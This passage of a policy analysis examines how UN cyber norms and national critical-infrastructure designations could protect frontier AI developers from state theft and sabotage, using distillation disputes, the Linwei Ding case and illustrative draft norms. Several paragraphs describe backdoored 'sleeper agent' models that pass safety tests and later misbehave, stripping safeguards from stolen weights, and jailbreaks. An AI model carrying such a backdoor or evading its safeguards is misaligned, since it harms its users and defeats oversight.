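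The first plenary opened in New York on 20 July under Egriselda López of El Salvador, whose government had regretted the loss of the list of sectors a year earlier. Delegates adopted the agenda that day without objection. In the United Nations' transcript of the opening meeting, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a UN official lists critical infrastructure, AI and the "potential further development" of the norms among the pressing issues. The old disagreement soon returned. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAMIB, says that the Russian delegation particularly emphasised legally binding agreements. In *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, emphasised concrete action against threats such as attacks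 on hospitals.

Critical infrastructure became the subject of both thematic groups. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary written with the help of AI tools, describes the first group's subject as new threats and technological developments that affect such infrastructure. Australia and Egypt lead that group. The second, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, deals with the basic capacities that countries need to protect their critical infrastructure and apply the agreed framework. States probably found both subjects easier to accept because neither requires a decision about new norms.

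Several delegations spoke about disruption to undersea cables, satellites and data centres. Others said AI strengthens attackers by finding software flaws, speeding up attacks and letting less skilled hackers carry them out. According to UNIDIR, states also asked the groups not to duplicate other UN bodies' work on AI. That request could make it harder to discuss AI systems as targets, since a delegation that dislikes the subject can say it belongs in another body.

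Pakistan's delegate did raise espionage, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that states increasingly use cyber instruments for "espionage, sabotage, or political influence", often through proxies, criminals or spyware companies. He put spying first in a list of threats to international security, much as the GGE of 2010 had named intelligence alongside warfare. Describing espionage as a threat, however, falls well short of asking states to stop. The 2025 report does not contain the word "espionage", and neither do any of the 19 statements that governments and the EU attached to it.

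The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. López circulated guiding questions in November, and experts nominated by governments can brief delegates. The meetings are informal, so the groups can send draft recommendations to the plenary but cannot adopt a norm themselves. The plenary could therefore adopt a new norm on any of these targets in 2027 at the earliest, and a single state could block it.

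## Frontier AI developers under the existing norms, 2025 to 2026

Because the 2025 UN report only expresses concern about AI systems, norm (f) covers an AI developer only if the developer's own government has designated it as critical infrastructure. Britain, the European Union and Australia treat data centres as critical infrastructure, but neither they nor the United States have a separate category for AI developers. A proposal from August 2026 would create one in the United States. This would help against sabotage, but most known cases and accusations involve copying.

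### What a spy would want

A frontier model's weights cost billions of dollars in data, computing and research to develop, according to *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Yet a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief still needs expensive chips to run the model, but avoids the much greater expense of training it. The thief can also retrain it to remove the safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

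Training methods are worth stealing too. They include the software that makes thousands of chips work together, the techniques for preparing data, and the record of which experiments failed. Weights lose much of their value when a better model comes out, but methods help a rival build its next model. Methods are also harder to secure, because engineers remember them.

The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger is the theft of models a company has not released. These may be more capable than anything on sale, and some help automate AI research. The article warns that Chinese hackers could learn more about these models than American security officials know. Nobody can buy access to an unreleased model, so a foreign service that wants one has to break in or recruit an employee.

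Developers also hold material that any intelligence service would want. ARI reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious software flaws, which could be used to break into other networks until the software's makers repair them. The American armed forces use AI for planning and targeting and, according to press reports cited by ARI, have used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran. Washington distinguishes commercial espionage from security espionage, and under that distinction a company that supplies an army is a legitimate target for spying.

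The companies probably could not keep out a determined intelligence service. RAND, a research institute, rates how well developers protect their model weights on a five-level scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A developer at that level can stop criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Another summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both companies below level 3, but the discrepancy matters little when the attacker is a state.

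Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that developers have started to recruit from the intelligence services. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what would most improve AI security, and they put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security, but those companies do not sell the top-ranked measure, which is a government strategy.

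### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft was by an employee and did not include model weights. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that turns thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

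On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, American prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government. In his case, they pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level in computing power. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations.

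The judge, Vince Chhabria, did not think this was enough. On 20 August he threw out all seven espionage counts and upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was sentenced to a year in prison, less one day, and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

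The prosecutors had caught Ding and had his files and his messages to investors, but they could not prove that he meant to help the Chinese state. A government that sees only the traces of a remote hacker would find it even harder to prove the commercial purpose needed to show a breach of the 2015 US–China pledge. The pledge did not cover Ding's theft in any case, because nobody showed that Beijing had ordered or supported it.

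Sanctions required less proof. In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the sanctions law applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law applies whether or not a government was behind the theft.

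The Cipher Brief also mentions a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, in which a hacker entered the company's internal messaging system and exposed details of its designs. OpenAI reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

### The accusations of distillation

In 2026 the American government complained most about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers without copying its weights. For example, a company that wants a cheap model for programming can write 100,000 programming tasks, send them to a stronger model, and train its own model to give similar answers. The new model has different weights, and usually fewer of them, but it programs more like the stronger one. The company doesn't have to break into a server, but it can copy only the output that customers can see.

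Developers often distil their own models, and Anthropic accepts that the technique can be legitimate. The dispute is about competitors who disguise themselves as ordinary customers. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions. Anthropic then accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* gives the breakdown:

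| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Not specified |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Basic logic and alignment techniques |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, thus accounted for about 1 per cent of the traffic. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. That helps to explain why Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the search for distillers to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

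The White House adopted the accusation on 23 April. In a memorandum to government departments, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to the memorandum, the entities used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, work with them on defences and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable, but announced no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the State Department sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments.

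The accusations became more specific in July, when a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In an advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distillation since late 2024, and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

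The evidence that someone distilled American models on a large scale is fairly strong, since it comes from several companies' records and from government agencies. But outsiders cannot check most of it, and the companies gain if Washington restricts their competitors. It also does not show how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not establish this for any particular company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about Chinese AI as a whole.

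Even if every accusation is true, the UN norms hardly apply. The distillers are companies, and norm (f) covers a state only if it conducts the activity or knowingly supports it. A government can know what its companies are doing without supporting them. Distillation also did not stop the models from working for everyone else. American law is unclear too, because courts have not settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill under which the US government would publish a list of distillers and could sanction them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had not put any company on its export blacklist over distillation.

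### China's reply

China denies the accusations and disputes that distillation is wrong. In April, its foreign ministry called the memorandum groundless and a smear on the achievements of Chinese industry. The embassy in Washington added that China takes intellectual property protection seriously. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

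The commerce ministry responded more fully, describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of double standards and of trying to monopolise computing power, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai likewise saw the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls.

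The ministry is right about the technique, but this does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. American companies do build on Chinese work. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had based a product on one of Moonshot's models. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. The stronger Chinese argument, which is correct under the existing norms, is that breaking a company's terms of use is a commercial matter and not an attack by one state on another.

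### Data centres and developers in national law

Governments have found it easier to designate the buildings where AI runs than the companies that create it.

| Jurisdiction | Data centres | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No sector of their own, partly covered by information technology and communications | No sector of their own, arguably part of information technology |
| United Kingdom | Critical national infrastructure since September 2024 | Not designated as a category |
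| European Union | Listed as digital infrastructure | Not listed, but subject to security duties under the AI Act |
| Australia | Covered if they serve governments or other critical infrastructure | Not listed |

The American list includes the information technology sector, which covers companies that produce software and provide computing services. The United States could therefore argue that its AI developers are already critical infrastructure. A foreign government might reasonably reply that it cannot know what to avoid if the sector could include any software company.

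Britain designated data centres as critical infrastructure in September 2024, its first addition since space and defence in 2015. With the designation, the government promises operators support in a crisis. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to add legal duties for larger data centres. Britain defines critical infrastructure partly by whether its "loss or compromise" could significantly affect national security. A government could fit the theft of model weights into that definition more easily than into the American one, which refers to incapacity and destruction.

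In the EU, the NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires data centre and cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It does not list AI developers, though one that sells cloud computing may fall under it. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware they run on. That duty covers theft of weights, but it binds the developer rather than foreign spies, and it does not designate the developer as critical infrastructure.

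Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers "data storage or processing". That category applies mainly to companies that handle data for governments or important data for other critical infrastructure. An AI developer could qualify by providing such a service, but not just by training a powerful model.

Under norm (f), it matters whether a government has designated the data centre or the developer as critical infrastructure. If a hacker changed a model's weights on a server in a British data centre, the power, cooling and machines would all still work, so the data centre's owner would still be providing everything it sold. Britain could argue that corrupting a customer's files damages the data centre, but its case would be simpler if it had also designated the developer.

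### The proposal to designate the AI sector

ARI wants the US president to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include model developers and their weights, the data centres that run AI, the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. The Cipher Brief suggested a similar sector, "AI and Advanced Computing", a year earlier.

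Under ARI's proposal, one federal agency would take charge of the sector's security and work with the companies on standards. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share their findings where the law allowed. Developers would have to report serious incidents under a 2022 law, and the government would identify the most important companies so it could help them first. ARI also wants Congress to fund research into better defences and to have CISA audit AI data centres and develop enforceable standards. Designation alone would not bring a developer up to RAND's level 4 or 5.

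In 2024, the government rejected comparable proposals for space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology). Officials said space was already too much a part of other sectors for a separate one to make sense, and the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Both objections could apply to AI, because it is spreading through every sector and the information technology sector arguably includes its developers.

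ARI answers that space already had capable regulators, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. It adds that AI faces unusual threats, such as poisoned training data, stolen weights and distillation. The point about regulators is persuasive, but the list of threats is less so, because the theft of valuable files is an old problem and distillation doesn't interrupt any service.

Theft also fits poorly with the legal definition. American law defines "critical infrastructure" as systems whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety. Theft does not incapacitate or destroy a model. ARI has a stronger case on outages and sabotage, since many products depend on models from a few companies. An American designation would therefore rest on much the same kinds of harm as norm (f).

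Another difficulty is that the sector would be broad, ranging from chip factories to chatbots. ARI would have CISA and NIST, the federal standards agency, determine which companies belong. Foreign states would not know which companies the government had designated unless it published the list. The government could also help developers without designating them. In June 2026, the White House offered "willing" companies partnerships to secure advanced AI, which would suit a company that wanted threat intelligence but no new obligations.

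### Three acts against a designated developer

Suppose the United States adopts ARI's proposal and names a developer as part of the new sector. In peacetime, a hacker working for a foreign intelligence service enters the developer's network. The table shows how norm (f) would apply to three things the hacker might do there.

| Condition | Copies the weights | Secretly alters the weights | Shuts down a service hospitals depend on |
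|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary to international law | Disputed | Probably | Yes, barring an exception such as self-defence |
| Intentional | He means to copy, not to harm | Yes | Yes |
| Damages or impairs | No | Probably | Yes |
| Affects services to the public | No | Not required if the change is damage | Yes |
| **Norm (f) applies without designation** | **No** | **Probably not** | **Perhaps, because of the hospitals** |
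| **Norm (f) applies with designation** | **No** | **Probably** | **Yes** |

Copying a developer's weights neither damages nor impairs anything, because the developer still has its model and its customers still get answers. Designating the developer as critical infrastructure changes its status but not the effect of the theft. A government that shares the African Union's view of sovereignty could call the intrusion illegal, but that would satisfy only the first condition.

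Norm (f) is about damage to infrastructure, and the loss from stolen weights falls on the owner's business. The victim's government might argue that the theft damaged the weights by destroying their value, which depended on secrecy, but that argument would also turn the norm into a ban on stealing almost any secret from a designated company.

The case is harder if the developer takes the model offline to look for the intruder and hospitals lose the service for a day. The theft has then led to an interruption, but the norm probably still does not cover the theft because the hacker did not intend to interrupt the service.

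The copied weights may also help with later sabotage, much as an electricity company's network plans would. Someone who has them can use his own computers to search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, without the developer seeing the attempts. The access he used to copy the weights may also let him overwrite them.

**Altering the weights.** The hacker might retrain the model slightly so that it inserts a hidden flaw whenever it writes software for a certain bank but answers everyone else as before. The Cipher Brief describes experiments in which researchers built such "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests and misbehaved later. ARI notes that such a fault is hard to detect from a model's answers and could spread to every product built on the model.

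A real attack in July 2025 came close to this, although it did not touch any weights. Someone inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a mistake in the code.

It is arguable whether a hidden change counts as damage before anyone triggers it. The model still works, just as the electricity company still operated with a dormant program on its network. But that program was separate from the equipment that supplied the power, whereas here the hacker has changed the product itself. The developer is distributing a model that will work against some of its users. Most people would call a medicine damaged if someone had secretly changed its formula, even before a patient took it. On that reading, norm (f) applies as soon as the hacker saves the altered weights. The norm would also protect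 an unreleased model, because damage, unlike impairment, does not have to affect a public service.

Designation matters most here because without it, the government would have to show that the developer already belonged to a broad sector such as information technology, or wait until the altered model damaged someone else's critical infrastructure.

Suppose doctors use the developer's model to read scans, and the hacker disables it for two days. If the developer has been designated as critical infrastructure, norm (f) clearly applies, because the hacker deliberately impaired a service to the public. The norm may also apply without designation, because most governments count hospitals as critical infrastructure, but the attacking state could then claim that it was aiming at a software company and did not mean to disrupt health care. Designation would remove that excuse, because the company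 itself would be protected.

Not every shutdown would meet the conditions. ARI says losing 0.1 per cent of the data packets sent between machines can stall a model's training. A hacker could use this to delay a rival's next model by months without breaking equipment or interrupting service to customers. The norm would probably not cover that, even though the delay might hurt the developer more than a two-day outage.

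A further problem is that an American designation might not cover data centres abroad, because states designate infrastructure within their own jurisdiction. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Those attacks took place in a war, and norm (f) covers only digital operations. But if a state had hacked the same data centres and shut them down in peacetime, the United States could have said that the attack impaired an American developer's service, and the attacking state could have replied that it touched only machines in the Emirates. The developer would be safer if both governments had designated their part of the system.

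## What a norm for frontier AI developers could say, and whether states would accept it

Designating an AI developer as critical infrastructure would help protect it from sabotage but not from theft, so states that wanted to protect model weights from each other's spies would have to write a new norm. A ban on stealing weights for any purpose would protect developers best, but intelligence services would lose the most from it. Nothing the United States and China announced about AI in 2026 appears to restrict such theft.

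### Four illustrative drafts

The sentences in this table are illustrations, not proposals that any government has made.

| Norm | Illustrative draft | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | In peacetime, a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that intentionally corrupts or disables AI models developed in another state, or disrupts their training. | Norm (f), on critical infrastructure |
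| Commercial theft | A state should not conduct or knowingly support the theft of AI model weights with the intent of giving its own companies a competitive advantage. | The 2015 US–China pledge |
| Any theft | A state should not conduct or knowingly support the unauthorised copying of unpublished AI model weights for any purpose. | None among the UN norms; China's 2020 data security initiative comes closest |
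| Safety teams | A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity to harm the information systems of an AI developer's safety and security teams, or use such teams for malicious activity. | Norm (k), on emergency response teams |

The sabotage norm would go further than norm (f). It would protect a developer even if its government had not designated it as critical infrastructure, and it would cover hacking that stalls a training run for months without interrupting any service. Under paragraph 10 of the 2015 UN report, a state could still carry out such an operation if it had a legal justification, such as self-defence.

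The norm on commercial theft would add little to existing promises. Weights are confidential business information, so the 2015 pledge and the G20 declaration already cover them if the thief intends to help a company. The new norm would also keep the clause about intent, which is a poor fit for weights because the same file can be used to plan military operations and to write software for a bank. A government accused of commercial theft could always point to a military use, often truthfully.

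A ban on any theft would avoid that problem, because the victim's government would only have to show that a state's hackers had copied the weights. The draft covers only unpublished weights because companies let anyone download some models. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) gives DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 as Chinese examples, and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 as American ones. The ban would not cover distillation, or theft by an employee like Linwei Ding unless a state had directed or supported him. Like Sven Herpig's red flag for electricity grids, it would put a kind of target off limits whatever the spy's purpose.

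The norm on safety teams follows norm (k) in both protecting the teams and restricting their use. A developer's security team keeps intruders out, while its safety team tests whether a model would help someone build a weapon, deceive its users or escape control. If a foreign service disabled the safety team's systems, a dangerous fault might go unnoticed and could hurt people in the attacker's country too. In return for this protection, governments would have to keep safety teams out of offensive work. A rival might well doubt that they would, since developers hold lists of unfixed software flaws and recruit from intelligence services.

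This norm would also need to define the protected teams more clearly than norm (k), which covers only teams that a state has authorised. Without a published list, a company could describe many of its other engineers as safety staff. "Harm" would also be as vague as it is in norm (k). A spy who read the safety team's files would learn which tricks defeat a model's safeguards, but it is doubtful whether this would count as harming the team's systems.

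The next table applies the drafts to six things a foreign intelligence service might do.

| Act | Sabotage norm | Commercial theft norm | Ban on any theft | Safety team norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies weights for its armed forces | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Copies weights for a company at home | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Copies training methods | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
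| Reads managers' email to learn what the next model can do | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Secretly alters the weights | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Wipes the security team's computers | Not covered, unless it also disrupts a model | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

Drafters could add training methods to either theft norm. But a foreign company can acquire some of those methods without hacking, by hiring one of the developer's engineers, and investigators would find it much harder to show that a state had stolen a technique than that it had stolen a file.

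### Why rivals might agree not to steal weights

The best argument for a norm against stealing model weights is that stolen weights may not stay with the thief. A state that copies a model has to store it somewhere and give its own engineers access. Criminals can then steal the copy or bribe someone to hand it over. They can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and use it against anyone, including the state that first stole it.

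Each extra copy of a model raises the risk that criminals will obtain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every organisation holding a model has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of losing it to criminals. If two foreign intelligence services steal copies from the developer, the annual risk of a leak rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). The developer can do nothing about the increase, because it does not control the other two copies.

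Something similar has already happened with hacking tools. In 2017, weeks after hackers published tools stolen from the NSA, the WannaCry malware used one of the leaked techniques to spread around the world, disrupting hospitals in England and payments at petrol stations in China.

The US and Chinese governments both say they fear this kind of misuse. In May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a joint protocol meant mainly to keep advanced models away from non-state groups, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). In September, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries could work together to guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the May summit that a model built in either San Francisco or Shenzhen could cause catastrophic harm anywhere.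 It noted that current models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to catch up soon.

But a shared fear of terrorists doesn't necessarily give both governments an interest in a norm against model theft. Each may trust its own intelligence service to keep a stolen model secure and worry only about the other's. Companies in both countries also publish capable models, so a criminal group may not need a stolen one. The argument is therefore strongest for models well ahead of anything available online, particularly those their developers have held back as dangerous, such as Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it.

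*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that one reason hostile states sometimes work together on sensitive technology is a danger that crosses borders and that no state can manage alone. It cites agreements between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. The leak of a powerful model to criminals would be the same sort of danger.

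A state may also help a rival for its own safety. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had such locks, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The United States could similarly share methods for protecting model weights from criminals. But better security at a Chinese developer would also keep out American spies, whereas locks on Soviet warheads did not stop American intelligence from counting them.

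Bucknall and colleagues wrote mainly about joint research, which can strengthen a rival, expose secrets or give someone a chance to plant a back door in shared systems. A promise not to steal carries much less of this risk, because each state keeps the promise on its own and hands over nothing. However, each state gives up the intelligence it could have gained by stealing.

### Military uses and unequal gains

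A government could give up a lot by agreeing to a ban on all theft of frontier models. Armed forces already use these models, so the government would be agreeing not to steal a potential weapon. The United States has long held that spying on foreign weapons is legitimate, so it would need a reason to treat a model differently from the plans for a fighter plane.

A government might want to copy a model for defence. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says that in November 2026 Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If a rival's armed forces had an unpublished model of that kind, defenders would learn a lot by running a copy against their own networks. A ban on any theft would forbid them from taking that copy.

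Under a mutual ban, the country that is behind would also give up more than the leader would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the follower could gain 10 points from the leader's best model, while the leader could gain only 2 from the follower's. The follower also has less to protect, especially if its companies publish many of their models anyway. In 2026 the follower is China, though its interest in a ban would grow if its companies moved ahead or stopped publishing.

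A deal could compensate China with something else, most obviously advanced chips. But Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips for the same reason that it wants to protect weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip export controls were not part of the September talks. In November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the restrictions, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China would be giving up access to stolen models without gaining legal access to the chips it needs to build its own.

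### Deterrence that depends on spying

Some proposals for keeping peace between AI powers assume that these powers will spy on each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this arrangement, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state has less reason to try because it knows this in advance.

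In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a similar arrangement, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would prefer an internationally coordinated halt to the most advanced AI development. They rate the arrangement's risk of war as high, and think it stays stable only if states can see a good deal of one another's AI projects and can sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold today, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

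The sabotage norm would forbid the act that this arrangement depends on. Governments that took the idea seriously would either reject the norm or add an exception for dangerous projects, and each state would then decide for itself which projects were dangerous.

A ban on stealing weights fits much better with this kind of deterrence. Supporters of this deterrence want states to watch rival projects and be able to stop them, which states can do without a copy of the rival's model. Theft could even defeat the purpose by giving a second state the capability that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which is easier when there are fewer copies.

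According to Barnett and Scher, developers' defences would have to be strong enough to stop thieves who do not work for a state, yet weak enough for states to see and interfere with each other's progress. A network that lets in foreign intelligence services is hard to secure reliably against skilled criminal gangs, because gangs improve and sometimes buy or steal those services' tools.

### Watching a developer without copying its weights

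A norm could in principle forbid copying a model's weights without forbidding observation of the developer, because an intelligence service can judge a rival's progress without taking the weights. It needs to know how many chips a developer is using, how long a training run will last and what the resulting model can do. Satellite images show the size of a data centre, and internal emails and test results describe the model. A service that distrusted the test results could question the model itself through a stolen employee account.

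The size of the files would help investigators tell the two apart. Copying a one-terabyte model out of a network at one megabyte per second takes nearly 12 days, while copying 100 megabytes of emails takes less than two minutes. A developer that limits and records outgoing data would have a fair chance of noticing the theft of the model but could easily miss the theft of the emails. This only works against remote hackers, because an employee can carry a terabyte out of the building on a small drive.

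A norm on model weights could leave observation unmentioned, just as the 1972 arms-control agreements protected spy satellites without naming them. Governments would not have to approve of observation, and each country would continue to prosecute the foreign spies it caught.

The arrangement would still have two serious weaknesses. A hacker who can read test results may be a few steps away from accessing the weights, and a developer that discovers the intrusion cannot know whether he would have copied them. The observing state would also be free to copy training methods, so a ban on copying weights would limit the number of dangerous models in circulation but do much less to preserve a developer's lead.

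Open observation would avoid the need for break-ins. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries make unarmed flights over one another's territory. The aircraft carry only agreed sensors with set levels of detail, and the country below may inspect them before the flight. An AI version might use agreed devices in data centres that report how many chips are running but cannot read the weights. Bucknall and colleagues find that research on such verification may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals.

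It would probably take years, though, and Open Skies is not an encouraging political precedent. The United States left the treaty in 2020, Russia left in 2021, and China never joined.

### When a promise not to steal would hold

Suppose that a government has promised not to steal weights and is tempted to do it anyway. It keeps the gain whether or not anyone catches it, because nobody can make it return every copy of a file. It pays a penalty only if the victim detects the theft. A government that looks only at these costs and benefits will therefore keep its promise only if

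chance of detection × penalty > gain.

Suppose the gain from a theft is 10 and the penalty is 20. The chance of detection must then exceed 10 ÷ 20, or one half, to deter the theft. If the chance is 40 per cent, the expected penalty is 8, and the theft is still worthwhile.

| Gain | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | More than 50% |
| 10 | 40 | More than 25% |
| 15 | 20 | More than 75% |
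| 10 | 8 | Impossible, as even certain detection is not enough |

The third row is closer to the position of a country that is behind, which gains more from each theft. The last row shows why better detection achieves nothing if the victim only protests.

Detection here means that the victim notices the theft and traces it convincingly to a state. Under the norm on commercial theft, the victim also has to show what the thief wanted the weights for. Suppose that the chance of success is 80 per cent for noticing, 80 per cent for tracing and 50 per cent for proving the purpose, each given success in the earlier steps. Under a ban on any theft, the overall chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, which is enough in the first row of the table. Under the norm on commercial theft, it falls to 32 per cent, and the promise fails. Because purpose is hard to prove, states would find the commercial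 norm easier to break, and they would find it easier to sign for much the same reason.

The penalty may be harder to raise than the chance of detection. Washington already limits chip sales to China for other reasons, so it cannot threaten to impose those limits as a punishment for theft. It could offer to relax them as a reward for restraint, but the Commerce Department moved in the opposite direction in November. It could also impose sanctions, and the threat of them probably helped reduce Chinese hacking before the 2015 pledge. But the United States has often accepted successful spying without penalty, and a foreign government would take that into account.

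The formula leaves out some reasons for keeping a promise. A government may care about the wider relationship, or expect its rival to respond by breaking other promises. Both concerns add to the penalty and are hard to measure. A government may also overestimate its ability to hide, in which case even a high actual chance of detection would not deter it.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

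According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the two countries agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which looked likely to end a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety. American media had reported three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Theft between the two states was not among them, although Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed cyberattacks and spying in general.

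On 20 September, days before Xi's return visit, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent also wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

The two presidents accepted the idea in Washington that week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a text from China's State Council announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both AI passages, which are almost identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and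 the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither passage mentions espionage or the theft of models, and neither does *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) covers topics from Iran's nuclear programme to tolls on international waterways, but not spying.

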